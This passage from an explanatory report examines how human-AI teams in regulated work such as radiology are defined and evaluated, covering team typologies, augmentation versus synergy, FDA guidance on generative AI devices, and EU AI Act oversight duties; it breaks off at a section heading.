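# Human-AI teams in regulated work: dividing judgement between staff and AI systems

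## What a human-AI team is and what its operating model must settle

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose combined work produces a decision or an action. Organisations now plan for such teams in regulated work, which people may do only under rules that a public authority sets and enforces. The usual examples are medicine, aviation, banking and insurance. The people in these teams are mostly cognitive staff, employed for their judgement, such as radiologists, claims assessors, compliance analysts and pharmacists. When an AI system takes on part of the judging, someone has to divide the work again. The organisation sets out the new division in a target operating model, which describes who does what, with which authority, tools, checks and records.

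At a hypothetical hospital that screens smokers for lung cancer, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) used to look at each chest scan and decide whether to call the patient back for more tests. The hospital has since bought software that outlines suspicious spots and gives each scan a score, which the radiologist sees before she decides. She still signs the report, but her decision now depends on what the software outlined, whether she saw the outlines before or after forming her own view, and how much she trusts the score. The same doctor and software could miss more cancers or fewer under a different arrangement, so the hospital can't tell how well they perform together just from knowing how well each performs separately.

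Her job can also be divided into separate functions: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In the hypothetical hospital, the software does only part of the interpreting.

### What separates a team from a person with a tool

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses psychologists' long-standing definition of a team. A team has two or more members with a common goal, their own roles, and interdependence, which means that each member's work depends on what the others do. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are tools because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding with him. Several people who each report separately to a superior officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. An AI system can be a member only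 if it can work interdependently and with some autonomy.

Members also have to communicate, and they have to coordinate so that the right information reaches the right member at the right time. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people and one software agent jointly controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The software exchanged messages with its human partners well enough, in a restricted form of natural language, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. The people then began to match the software's behaviour, and coordination eventually broke down across the whole team.

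By this standard, the radiologist's software is a borderline case. It has a role and serves her goal, but the dependence is one-way because she uses its output and it needs no input from her. The dependence would be mutual if the software passed her the scans it could not score, then tried again using an earlier scan she supplied.

### Five arrangements under one name

Experiments on "human-AI teams" cover quite different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched three databases for experiments from before April 2025 and arrived at 53 papers containing 54 studies. They coded each study with categories from the psychology of all-human teams, then grouped the studies that matched on four traits: how members' tasks depend on one another, whether roles are interchangeable, who leads, and how messages travel. Five groups had at least three studies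 each.

| Type | Members | How the work passes | Roles | Leadership and messages | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | One person, one AI system | In sequence, one after the other | Different | One leader; messages go up and down a chain | 18 |
| Ad hoc Dependency | Three or more | All work together at once | Different | Shared; messages go freely between all | 11 |
| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | One person, one AI system | Back and forth | Different | One leader; messages go up and down a chain | 6 |
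| Paired Equanimity | One person, one AI system | Back and forth | Interchangeable | Shared; messages go freely | 4 |
| Group Equanimity | Three or more | All work together at once | Interchangeable | Shared; messages go freely between all | 3 |

The invented hospital has an AI Assistant team. In a typical study of this type, an AI system suggested a label for a photograph, such as a church or a golf ball, before a person chose the final one. Either could have done the job alone, and the hope was that they would do it better together. In the Forced Dependency type, neither can finish without the other. One study used a cooking video game in which the person could do some steps of the recipe and the AI system the rest. In an Ad hoc Dependency team, a human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator flew reconnaissance missions. In the two Equanimity types, all members do the same job.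 For example, a person and an AI system both drive cars in a football video game, or several people and an AI system agree on quiz answers by consensus.

Hughes and Habli conclude that a finding from one type of team is unlikely to carry over to another. A lesson about how a person and an AI system share the lead in the football game offers little to a hospital where one doctor decides every case. Matching the number of members is not enough, since three of the five types consist of one person and one AI system and still work in different ways. Matching the field of application is no more reliable. In a medical simulation from the sample, four people diagnosed and treated a patient while the AI system suggested diagnoses and ran the ventilation, and the traits that Hughes and Habli recorded for it match Ad hoc Dependency. Although the photograph-labelling studies involve golf balls rather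 than medical images, a manager who wants evidence on a radiologist with a score on her screen would learn more from them than from the simulation.

This argument rests on differences in structure. Hughes and Habli did not compare results across the types to see whether they differ. One of the two did all the coding, using categories that psychologists built for human teams and that had to be stretched somewhat to fit. The search found only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. Games were the most common field in the sample, and in 20 papers the team's goal was to win a game.

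Two gaps in the studies matter more for regulated work. None of the studies included a team with an outside leader, although a head of department or a compliance officer often has that role. They also didn't cover what psychologists call pooled interdependence, where members contribute without interacting. A hospital would have this arrangement if the radiologist and the software read each scan separately and a fixed rule combined their answers.

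Hughes and Habli also find it unclear how the AI system is more than a tool in the largest group, the AI Assistant type, where the person stays in control, makes the final decision and could do the whole task alone. If the definition of a team required the AI system to have unique abilities and be seen as a teammate, 25 of the 54 studies would drop out, including all 18 of the AI Assistant type. Defining a team by its joint output avoids this difficulty. The radiologist and her software form a human-AI team because their combined work produces the decision to call a patient back, whether or not she sees the software as a teammate.

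### Teammate or tool

People have long disagreed about whether to call software a teammate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, contrasts J. C. R. Licklider's view of the computer as a colleague with that of his contemporary Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to augment people. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, makes the fullest case against the word "teammate" in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*.

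His main objection is that a word presenting computers as people's partners obscures who is responsible. Computers are never liable or accountable, in law or in morals, and he expects that to remain true in every legal system. He approves of the US Air Force's decision to stop calling its drones "unmanned autonomous vehicles" and call them "remotely piloted vehicles", which makes clear that a pilot is responsible. He also thinks that the word leads to worse designs because it encourages engineers to imitate people. One team built a rescue robot that sent its operators written descriptions of what its camera picked up, when the video would have given them more information faster. He also expects users who want a humanlike partner to be disappointed. Shneiderman prefers the term "supertools", or "tele-bots" for devices that a person controls. In the invented hospital, his advice would favour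 a clear outline with a measurement beside it over a conversational paragraph about the scan.

The National Academies' committee knew these arguments but kept the word "team". It replied that team members need not be human, since armed forces have long worked with animals, and that what matters is what each member must do, know and contribute. Treating humans and AI systems as a team also lets designers draw on decades of research into how members adapt and back each other up, and the committee expected the need for coordination to grow as AI systems became more capable. It acknowledged that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what a good teammate needs. It also held that "team" does not imply equality, because members of a human-AI team can have very unequal authority and responsibility. In its view, the human should generally have authority over the AI system.

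The committee and Shneiderman both want a person in charge, and the committee also warns against AI systems with human-like features. They disagree about whether the word "team" itself does harm. The committee treats the question of who controls whom as separate from whether the members form a team, while Shneiderman thinks designers and users will confuse the two.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) bears indirectly on the worry about responsibility. It reports four studies with 1,801 participants, who judged morally serious mistakes for which responsibility was shared and unclear. Participants assigned more responsibility to a person working with an AI system than to a person working with another human, even when they imagined themselves as that person. The proposed explanation is that an AI system seems more constrained, so the human seems to be the one who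 had a choice. These findings are evidence against the fear that people will simply blame the machine, but they also suggest that the radiologist may be blamed for an error she had little practical chance of catching. Because the studies compared AI partners with human partners, they do not establish what effect calling the software a teammate has.

Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose the term "sidekick" instead. A simpler answer is enough for regulated work. Shneiderman's point about responsibility rules out any operating model that names an AI system as the party who answers for a decision. But it doesn't justify assessing the radiologist and the software separately, and the committee's way of thinking is more useful for deciding how to assess them.

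### What it means for the team to do better

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that the reader correctly clears. Augmentation means that the team performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that the team performs better than both the person alone and the AI system alone.

Suppose the invented hospital tests 1,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer. The figures are also invented, and the three teams represent three ways of arranging the work between the same radiologist and software.

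| Reader | Cancers flagged (of 100) | Healthy scans cleared (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 | 855 | 80% | 95% |
| AI system alone | 90 | 873 | 90% | 97% |
| Team A | 86 | 864 | 86% | 96% |
| Team B | 94 | 882 | 94% | 98% |
| Team C | 94 | 846 | 94% | 94% |

Team A shows augmentation without synergy. It beats the radiologist on both measures, but it misses four more cancers and raises nine more false alarms than the software alone. A hospital that tested the team only against the radiologist would report a success and never notice that the software did better on its own. Team B shows synergy.

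Team C finds more cancers than either member alone but also raises more false alarms. Whether it is better depends on *w*, the number of false alarms that one missed cancer is worth. Team C misses 6 cancers and raises 54 false alarms, so its weighted error total is 6*w* + 54, compared with 10*w* + 27 for the AI system alone and 20*w* + 45 for the radiologist alone. Team C beats the radiologist once *w* exceeds about 0.64, but it beats the AI system only once *w* exceeds 6.75. The same results therefore show augmentation if the hospital counts a missed cancer as five false alarms, and synergy if it counts it as ten. Somebody has to fix *w* before the test so that the hospital can't choose a value afterwards to suit the answer.

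A National Academies committee considered a human-AI team effective if it achieves synergy, meaning that it performs better than either the people or the AI system would alone. In the committee's judgement, this requires people to be able to understand and predict the AI system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. How often real teams achieve synergy has to be established from experiments.

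### What the operating model must settle

The National Academies report that designers need ways to make four analyses before anyone divides the work. The human-factors researcher Emilie Roth and her colleagues have set out these analyses, which cover the demands of the job, the ways to distribute it between people and AI systems, how the team members depend on each other in routine and unexpected conditions, and the trade-offs between the candidate teams. A regulated organisation then has to turn the analyses into decisions it can write down, and the invented hospital faces six of these.

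- Which functions does the AI system perform? Outlining a spot is interpretation, and booking the follow-up scan would be action. The committee found that people lose touch most when an AI system runs a whole function from gathering data to acting on it.
- At what level of autonomy, meaning how much of a function does the AI system perform without a person deciding or approving? The hospital can set a different level for each function, and can change it over time.
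- Which cases go to whom? The software might clear the scans with the lowest scores and pass on the rest. A rule by which the AI system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it is called deferral.
- What checks protect the decision? The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. One possible check is to have the radiologist record her own view before the outlines appear.
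- Who answers for the result? The model has to name people and give them the means of human oversight, which is both a duty and a practical ability to understand, check, override or stop the AI system. A radiologist with a full list and half a minute for each scan has the duty without the ability.
- What proof does the hospital need, before it starts and afterwards? It could begin with a shadow deployment, in which the software runs on live cases while the hospital records its outputs and hides them from those who decide. That would show how the software performs on the hospital's own patients. It would show nothing about how the radiologist responds to the outlines, because she would never see them, so the hospital would still have to test the two together.

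## Finding out what the FDA expects of the human-AI team

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a device. Since 2021 the agency has told developers to look at how well clinicians and AI systems perform together, which the hypothetical hospital still had to test with its radiologist and her software. But the FDA has never made this a general requirement. What a manufacturer has to prove depends on the product, and the FDA does not review some clinical software.

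The relevant documents carry very different legal weight. Congress wrote the definition of a device into law, and the FDA explains in guidance how it applies that law. Neither the principle about human-AI teams nor the discussion paper on generative AI that the FDA published in August 2026 is legally binding.

### The meaning of principle 7

The phrase "human-AI team" appears in the FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), a list of ten principles that the agency wrote with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Principle 7, "Focus Is Placed on the Performance of the Human-AI Team", applies to models with a "human in the loop", meaning that a person is involved between the model's output and the final result. Developers of these models should consider human factors (how people perceive, understand and use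 a device) and whether people can interpret the outputs. They should emphasise the team's performance "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation".

The word "just" shows that the regulators want results for the model alone as well as for the team. They named no measure of team performance and didn't say whether the team has to beat the clinician, the AI system or both. In the invented test of 1,000 scans, Team A did better than the radiologist but worse than the software, while Team B beat both. A developer could present either result as a focus on the human-AI team.

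Two other principles also mention the human-AI team. Under principle 8, developers should test a device in clinically relevant conditions, including the clinical environment and use by the team. Under principle 10, developers who retrain a model after release should have controls on changes that could make it less safe or less effective when the team uses it.

The FDA and its partners offered the ten principles as a foundation for good practice and hoped that other bodies would build on them. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules, published its own version, which kept the focus on the human-AI team. This gives the idea wider backing but doesn't make it binding, because each national authority decides what to do with the forum's documents.

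The three original regulators returned to principle 7 in the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), another set of non-binding principles. They define transparency as how clearly a developer communicates relevant information about a device, including its intended use, performance and, when available, its "logic", meaning how it reached an output. A developer should explain where the device fits into the clinical workflow and how its output should affect a professional's judgement. The intended use should make clear whether the device informs that judgement or replaces it.

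The FDA and its partners suggest that suppliers disclose known failure modes, name the patient groups that the data represent poorly, and explain how a site can run its own acceptance tests. A hospital can ask its supplier for each of these, which makes the suggestions more useful to it than principle 7 itself. The FDA and its partners also point out that training, alarms and on-screen warnings are part of the user interface, and that a warning may work best at a high-risk step. A note beside the outline saying that the software performs badly on scarred lungs would help the radiologist more than the same sentence in a manual.

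### When a clinician's ability to check removes software from regulation

Before asking what evidence the FDA wants about a product, the hospital needs to know whether the FDA regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA lists them in a report that the Act requires. They include electronic patient records, software that only stores or transfers data, and limited kinds of decision support for health care providers.

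Decision support falls outside the definition only if it meets four conditions, which are now in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

- The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
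- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software to decide about an individual patient.

The radiologist's software fails the first condition because it analyses scans, so it remains a device however well it explains its results. A program that reads a patient's record and suggests a drug, citing the guideline behind the suggestion, could meet all four conditions.

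The FDA changed its treatment of single recommendations in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had read the third condition narrowly, so software that gave a clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This policy, known as enforcement discretion, does not change the statute.

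Suppose a pharmacist's software finds only one suitable antibiotic for a patient with several allergies. Under the 2022 guidance, the developer had a reason to add weaker options to make a list. Now the developer can show only the one drug, with the guideline passage that supports it. This spares the pharmacist from reading filler, but she also doesn't have to choose between options, so more depends on whether she reads the passage.

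*What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (Legal 500, November 2026) still treats the January guidance as current policy. It warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's legal status even when the underlying technology stays the same. A hospital should therefore check the status of the version it is buying, and check again when the supplier adds features.

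The fourth condition is in tension with principle 7. Congress exempted this software because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations, but the Act does not require evidence that clinicians do so or that they notice when a recommendation is wrong. Access to the evidence can't fully protect against wrong recommendations, because clinicians are prone to automation bias. The FDA doesn't examine the human-AI team at all when software is exempt, so the hospital may be the first to test that team.

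### A device that needs no clinician to interpret its result

Software at the other extreme reaches a clinical result by itself. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months.

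The FDA based its decision on a study of images from 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have more than mild retinopathy (both numbers are invented). At those rates, the software would refer about 175 of the 200 and miss about 25. It would also refer 84 of the other 800.

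The study suited the job because nobody in the clinic would reinterpret the image, so the main thing to establish was the accuracy of the software's answer. The software still needed ordinary clinic staff to take usable photographs, so it mattered that the study took place in primary care and not in a specialist eye hospital. A hospital that used the same software to advise an eye doctor would have a different team, and the 2018 figures would not show how often the doctor made a mistake by following the software's advice.

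### The risk grid for generative AI

Generative AI is harder to test than IDx-DR, which has one kind of input and a short list of possible outputs. The FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce new text, images, audio or other content (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A user can ask such a system almost anything, and it may give different answers to the same question.

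On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The agency states on its web page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not set out what evidence the agency expects in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what it discusses. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, adds that the ideas apply only to software that already meets the definition of a device.

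The agency starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis describes what the software does, and the other describes how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the four positions on the activity axis:

- **Non-directive information.** The software informs without pointing to an action, as when it gives a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
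- **Action-directing information.** It tells someone what to do, for example with a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Supervised action.** It acts under a clinician's supervision, for example by starting a set of clinical orders.
- **Full autonomy.** It acts without that supervision.

Crowell & Moring also sum up this axis as the device's "degree of autonomy", which is easy to misread. Two of the four positions involve no action by the software. They differ in how strongly the output pushes a person towards a particular step, so a tool can move up the axis while a human still makes every decision. (General scales of autonomy, which the hospital will need when it divides up the work, don't always make this distinction.)

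The consequence axis runs from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports several of the agency's examples, three of which show why the grid needs both axes.

| Function | Activity axis | Consequence axis |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Action-directing information | High |
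| Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat infection | Full autonomy | Lower |
| Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient | Full autonomy | Higher |

The strep and stroke tools rank the same on the activity axis, and they differ in risk because of what happens if the software is wrong. The chest pain tool only gives information, but a patient who wrongly stays at home could die.

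The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render explain that an output can direct an action without using "recommend" or "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Suppose the hypothetical hospital buys a generative tool that drafts the radiologist's report. The tool gives information when it writes "nodule of 8 mm in the right upper lobe", but directs an action if it adds "repeat scan in three months". A conversation can also move from giving information to directing action over several turns, so the agency is considering how to assess whole conversations.

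The FDA is also considering whether patients face greater risk than professionals because they are less able to judge whether an output is reliable, and it raises a similar question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency notes that this concern appears consistent with the independent-review condition that decision-support software must meet to be exempt. The law firm also stresses that the discussion paper leaves the exemption unchanged and that the paper's framework doesn't exactly match the exemption's. For example, the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals.

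In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, under which manufacturers consider the probability and severity of harm. In her view, moving towards full autonomy makes harm more probable because there is less oversight.

That reading depends on supervisors catching errors. A hypothetical device might issue 50 wrong orders in every 1,000. If the supervising clinician stops 40 of them, ten reach patients. If she is rushed and stops only five, 45 reach patients, almost as many as under full autonomy. The difference in risk between the third and fourth positions on the axis therefore depends on how many errors the supervisor actually catches. A manufacturer could claim the safer position by adding an approval button, but the FDA would need evidence about the human-AI team to know whether the button had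 reduced the risk.

### Testing a device in the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA then considers how a company could show that a generative device is good enough to sell. No one can test every question a user might ask. Medical schools can't test a trainee on every patient she might meet either, so they examine her knowledge and then watch her work under supervision. In its announcement of the paper, the FDA describes a similar "competency" approach with two parts, which it calls benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

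Benchmarking means running the device through many standard tests outside patient care. The company would test the finished product, set up as it will be for users, and not only the foundation model (the general-purpose AI system) it is built on. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and a company would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk.

| Group | Elements | Examples of what testers would look for |
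|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 | Spotting emergencies, staying within the permitted scope, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | 4 | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses, communicating clearly |
| Generalisability | 2 | Consistent answers when wording changes, performance across groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | 1 | Safe planning, noticing when a tool has failed, stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

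The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The graders, including any language model used as a grader, should be independent of both the company and the developer of the foundation model. The FDA is also wary of public benchmarks. The foundation model may have seen the questions during training, the scores may be too bunched near the top to separate good systems from better ones, or the cases may not resemble real patients.

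Some of these elements concern the device's users. For example, the communication element covers automation bias, and the agentic element includes human checkpoints. But a benchmark can show only whether the device explains its uncertainty or stops at the checkpoint, not how a tired clinician responds.

That is one reason for the second part. The FDA is considering five methods of clinical confirmation, listed here from least to most rigorous. The last column is an inference from how each method works.

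| Method | What happens | Whether staff act on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | No |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases, and its outputs stay hidden from those giving care | No |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Only if the study includes staff |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases | They grade it and need not use it |
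| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Yes, where staff use the device in the study |

The agency suggests that a prospective study might not be necessary for every device, and Lenz finds the methods reasonable and familiar from other kinds of device. Actors may be a good way to test a tool that talks directly to patients. But if the tool advises professionals, a company could complete any of the first four methods without recording a clinical decision that a professional made with the tool's help. The radiologist's hospital would then learn that the drafting tool writes good reports, but not whether she corrects the bad ones.

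The proposed standard of comparison has the same limitation. Innolitics reports that where there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. This compares the AI system with people, so it can't establish augmentation or synergy. A device could match the median clinician and still make her slower or less accurate when she uses it.

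The analogy with medical training encourages this way of thinking because an exam certifies an individual. This thinking suits devices at the autonomous end of the activity axis, which work largely alone. Principle 7 is the better guide for devices nearer the other end, and a company following it would choose a method in which the intended users make decisions with the device.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

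Tests done before sale also go out of date. The company may change the model's instructions or the sources it searches, and the foundation model's developer may update the model without the company asking. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitored the device more closely after sale.

The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The company could repeat the benchmarks at intervals and compare the scores with the original pass marks. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The company could also watch for drift, a decline in performance as patients, data or parts of the model change. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and acknowledges that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

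Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. A study before sale tests one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm has a commercial interest, since it prepares FDA applications and proposed this change at a public FDA meeting in November 2024. Its point about the limits of a single study is still sound for software that keeps changing.

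The argument against relying on monitoring is that it finds a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. That may be tolerable for a tool that suggests a skin cream, but much less so for one that starts stroke treatment. Lenz notes that the FDA's device center has said data gathered after sale could fill some gaps in the evidence, but that in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to accept such data for this purpose. Under current quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks the agency may need new legal powers for some of its monitoring ideas.

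Repeated benchmarks and clinician reviews of sampled outputs test only the device, not the human-AI team. Neither would reveal that the radiologist had stopped reading the drafts closely because they were usually right. To detect that, the hospital has to record what she changed, what she let through, and how the cases turned out.

The radiologist learns over months where the drafting tool tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge useless. The FDA discusses ways for companies to detect changes in foundation models. It also discusses predetermined change control plans, in which a company uses its application to describe certain future changes, so that it can make them later without applying again. Hall Render doubts that companies can specify every change to a generative system in advance. Whatever the FDA decides, the hospital can require advance notice of updates in its contract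 and tell its staff when the tool changes.

### What the comments say and what may follow

Comments were due by 19 October 2026. People and organisations filed more than 500, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

One of them came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, developers of foundation models and health systems. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea of the two axes but objects that the FDA gives no consistent way to place a device on them. Two companies could describe similar products differently, and a small difference in wording could lead to a large difference in cost. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples, and requirements that rise gradually across the grid.

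The federation also opposes any presumption that a tool is riskier because patients use it. It wants the FDA to follow the path from the output to the clinical action and ask whether a qualified person reviews the output on the way. This is close to evaluating the human-AI team, although the federation doesn't put it that way. Its argument would be stronger if it also asked for proof that the reviewer catches errors, since assigning a reviewer may not lower the risk at all.

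The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also dislikes the word "competency", because it suggests that a device has general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies test the specific tasks a device will perform and state where it is unreliable. A hospital manager who knows only that software is "competent in radiology" has little basis for deciding which scans to send to it. A list of tasks with an error rate for each would help her decide.

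Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, identifies other gaps. The agency has not explained which generative tools count as devices, how much evidence it would require for each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). The firm warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

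Congress may act in the meantime. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill, open for comment until 1 December, that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The bill would also specify which AI health products the FDA would oversee and which the federal office for health information technology would oversee.

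### Whether the FDA has cleared a device that uses a language model

Covington also points out that FDA policy can appear in decisions on individual products before it appears in guidance. The agency accepted its first change control plans in 2020, years before it had guidance on them. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

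Reports conflict on whether any of these devices uses a large language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots. After the discussion paper came out, the trade publication MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". But the company UpDoc had announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its diabetes software, which UpDoc describes as the first of its kind to use language models that talk to patients.

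The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc in a letter dated 23 December and filed under the number K253281. It found UpDoc substantially equivalent to an existing device and put it in Class II, for moderate risk. The FDA's decision summary describes UpDoc as software that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a treatment plan from their healthcare provider.

McGuireWoods, a law firm, makes clear that the claim to be first is the company's own. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the FDA's summary names a conversation service and a clinical service, and states that the software computes the insulin instructions from settings that providers define. Innolitics, a consultancy, found the same division in a patent, where a language model talks with the patient and a clinical algorithm calculates the dose. *The Weekly Inference*, a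 newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, also describes the dosing logic as a fixed algorithm and the clearance as narrow.

Both reports can be right if "in a regulated way" means that generative AI makes the clinical decision. Taken literally, MedTech Dive's sentence is too broad, unless UpDoc has misdescribed its product. Most likely, the FDA has cleared a device in which a language model handles the conversation, and this clearance sets no precedent for a language model that chooses a dose.

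UpDoc also shows a division of work unlike the radiologist's. The clinician makes her main decisions in advance by setting the glucose targets, dosing rules and safety limits, and the software applies them while she is elsewhere. Checking each output would miss much of her contribution. To evaluate this team, a hospital would need to find out whether clinicians choose suitable settings for each patient, whether patients understand and report their readings correctly in conversation, and how soon anyone notices that a plan no longer suits the patient.

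## Finding out what other regulators require of the person in charge

The FDA looks mainly at the product a company wants to sell. Several other authorities set requirements for the organisation that uses the product and the person it puts in charge, but they differ on that person's role. Under the EU's AI Act, the person supervises an AI system, while California's insurance law requires them to make the decision themselves. In US banking, staff can do everything the supervisors' guidance describes without looking at an individual case.

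These rules also differ in legal force. As of late 2026, the EU's oversight duties have not yet begun, its rules on AI in drug factories are still in draft, and the US bank guidance is not enforceable.

### What the EU's AI Act requires an overseer to be able to do

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for hiring and credit scoring, and many medical devices. These duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives both definitions. If the invented hospital were in the EU, the software company would be the provider and the hospital the deployer.

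Article 14 tells the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the text as amended to July 2026, lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
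- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A provider can deliver some of these more easily than others. It can build a stop button, and an inspector can press it to check that it works. Making staff aware of automation bias is harder, and a radiologist who is well aware of it may still follow a wrong outline. The article sets no minimum share of errors that she has to catch.

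According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer, in this case the hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act does not define "support", but a hospital that allows a qualified radiologist half a minute for each scan would have trouble claiming to provide it.

The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell staff and their representatives before introducing it. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. The radiologist's power to override one score isn't enough to suspend use, so the operating model has to name someone who can switch the software off for the whole hospital.

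Deployers that breach Article 26 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the amended text.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act has a stricter staffing rule for remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database to identify them, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it.

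The word "separately" matters because the benefit of a second reviewer depends largely on the two reviewers judging independently. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 of every 100 false matches (an invented figure). If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only about 1 in 100. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, 10 in 100 still get through, and the deployer pays for a second reviewer who catches no mistakes.

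The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exemption, because police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems. Under a narrower protection in Article 26, police who use a system to search recorded material still may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on its output alone.

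### When the EU duties begin

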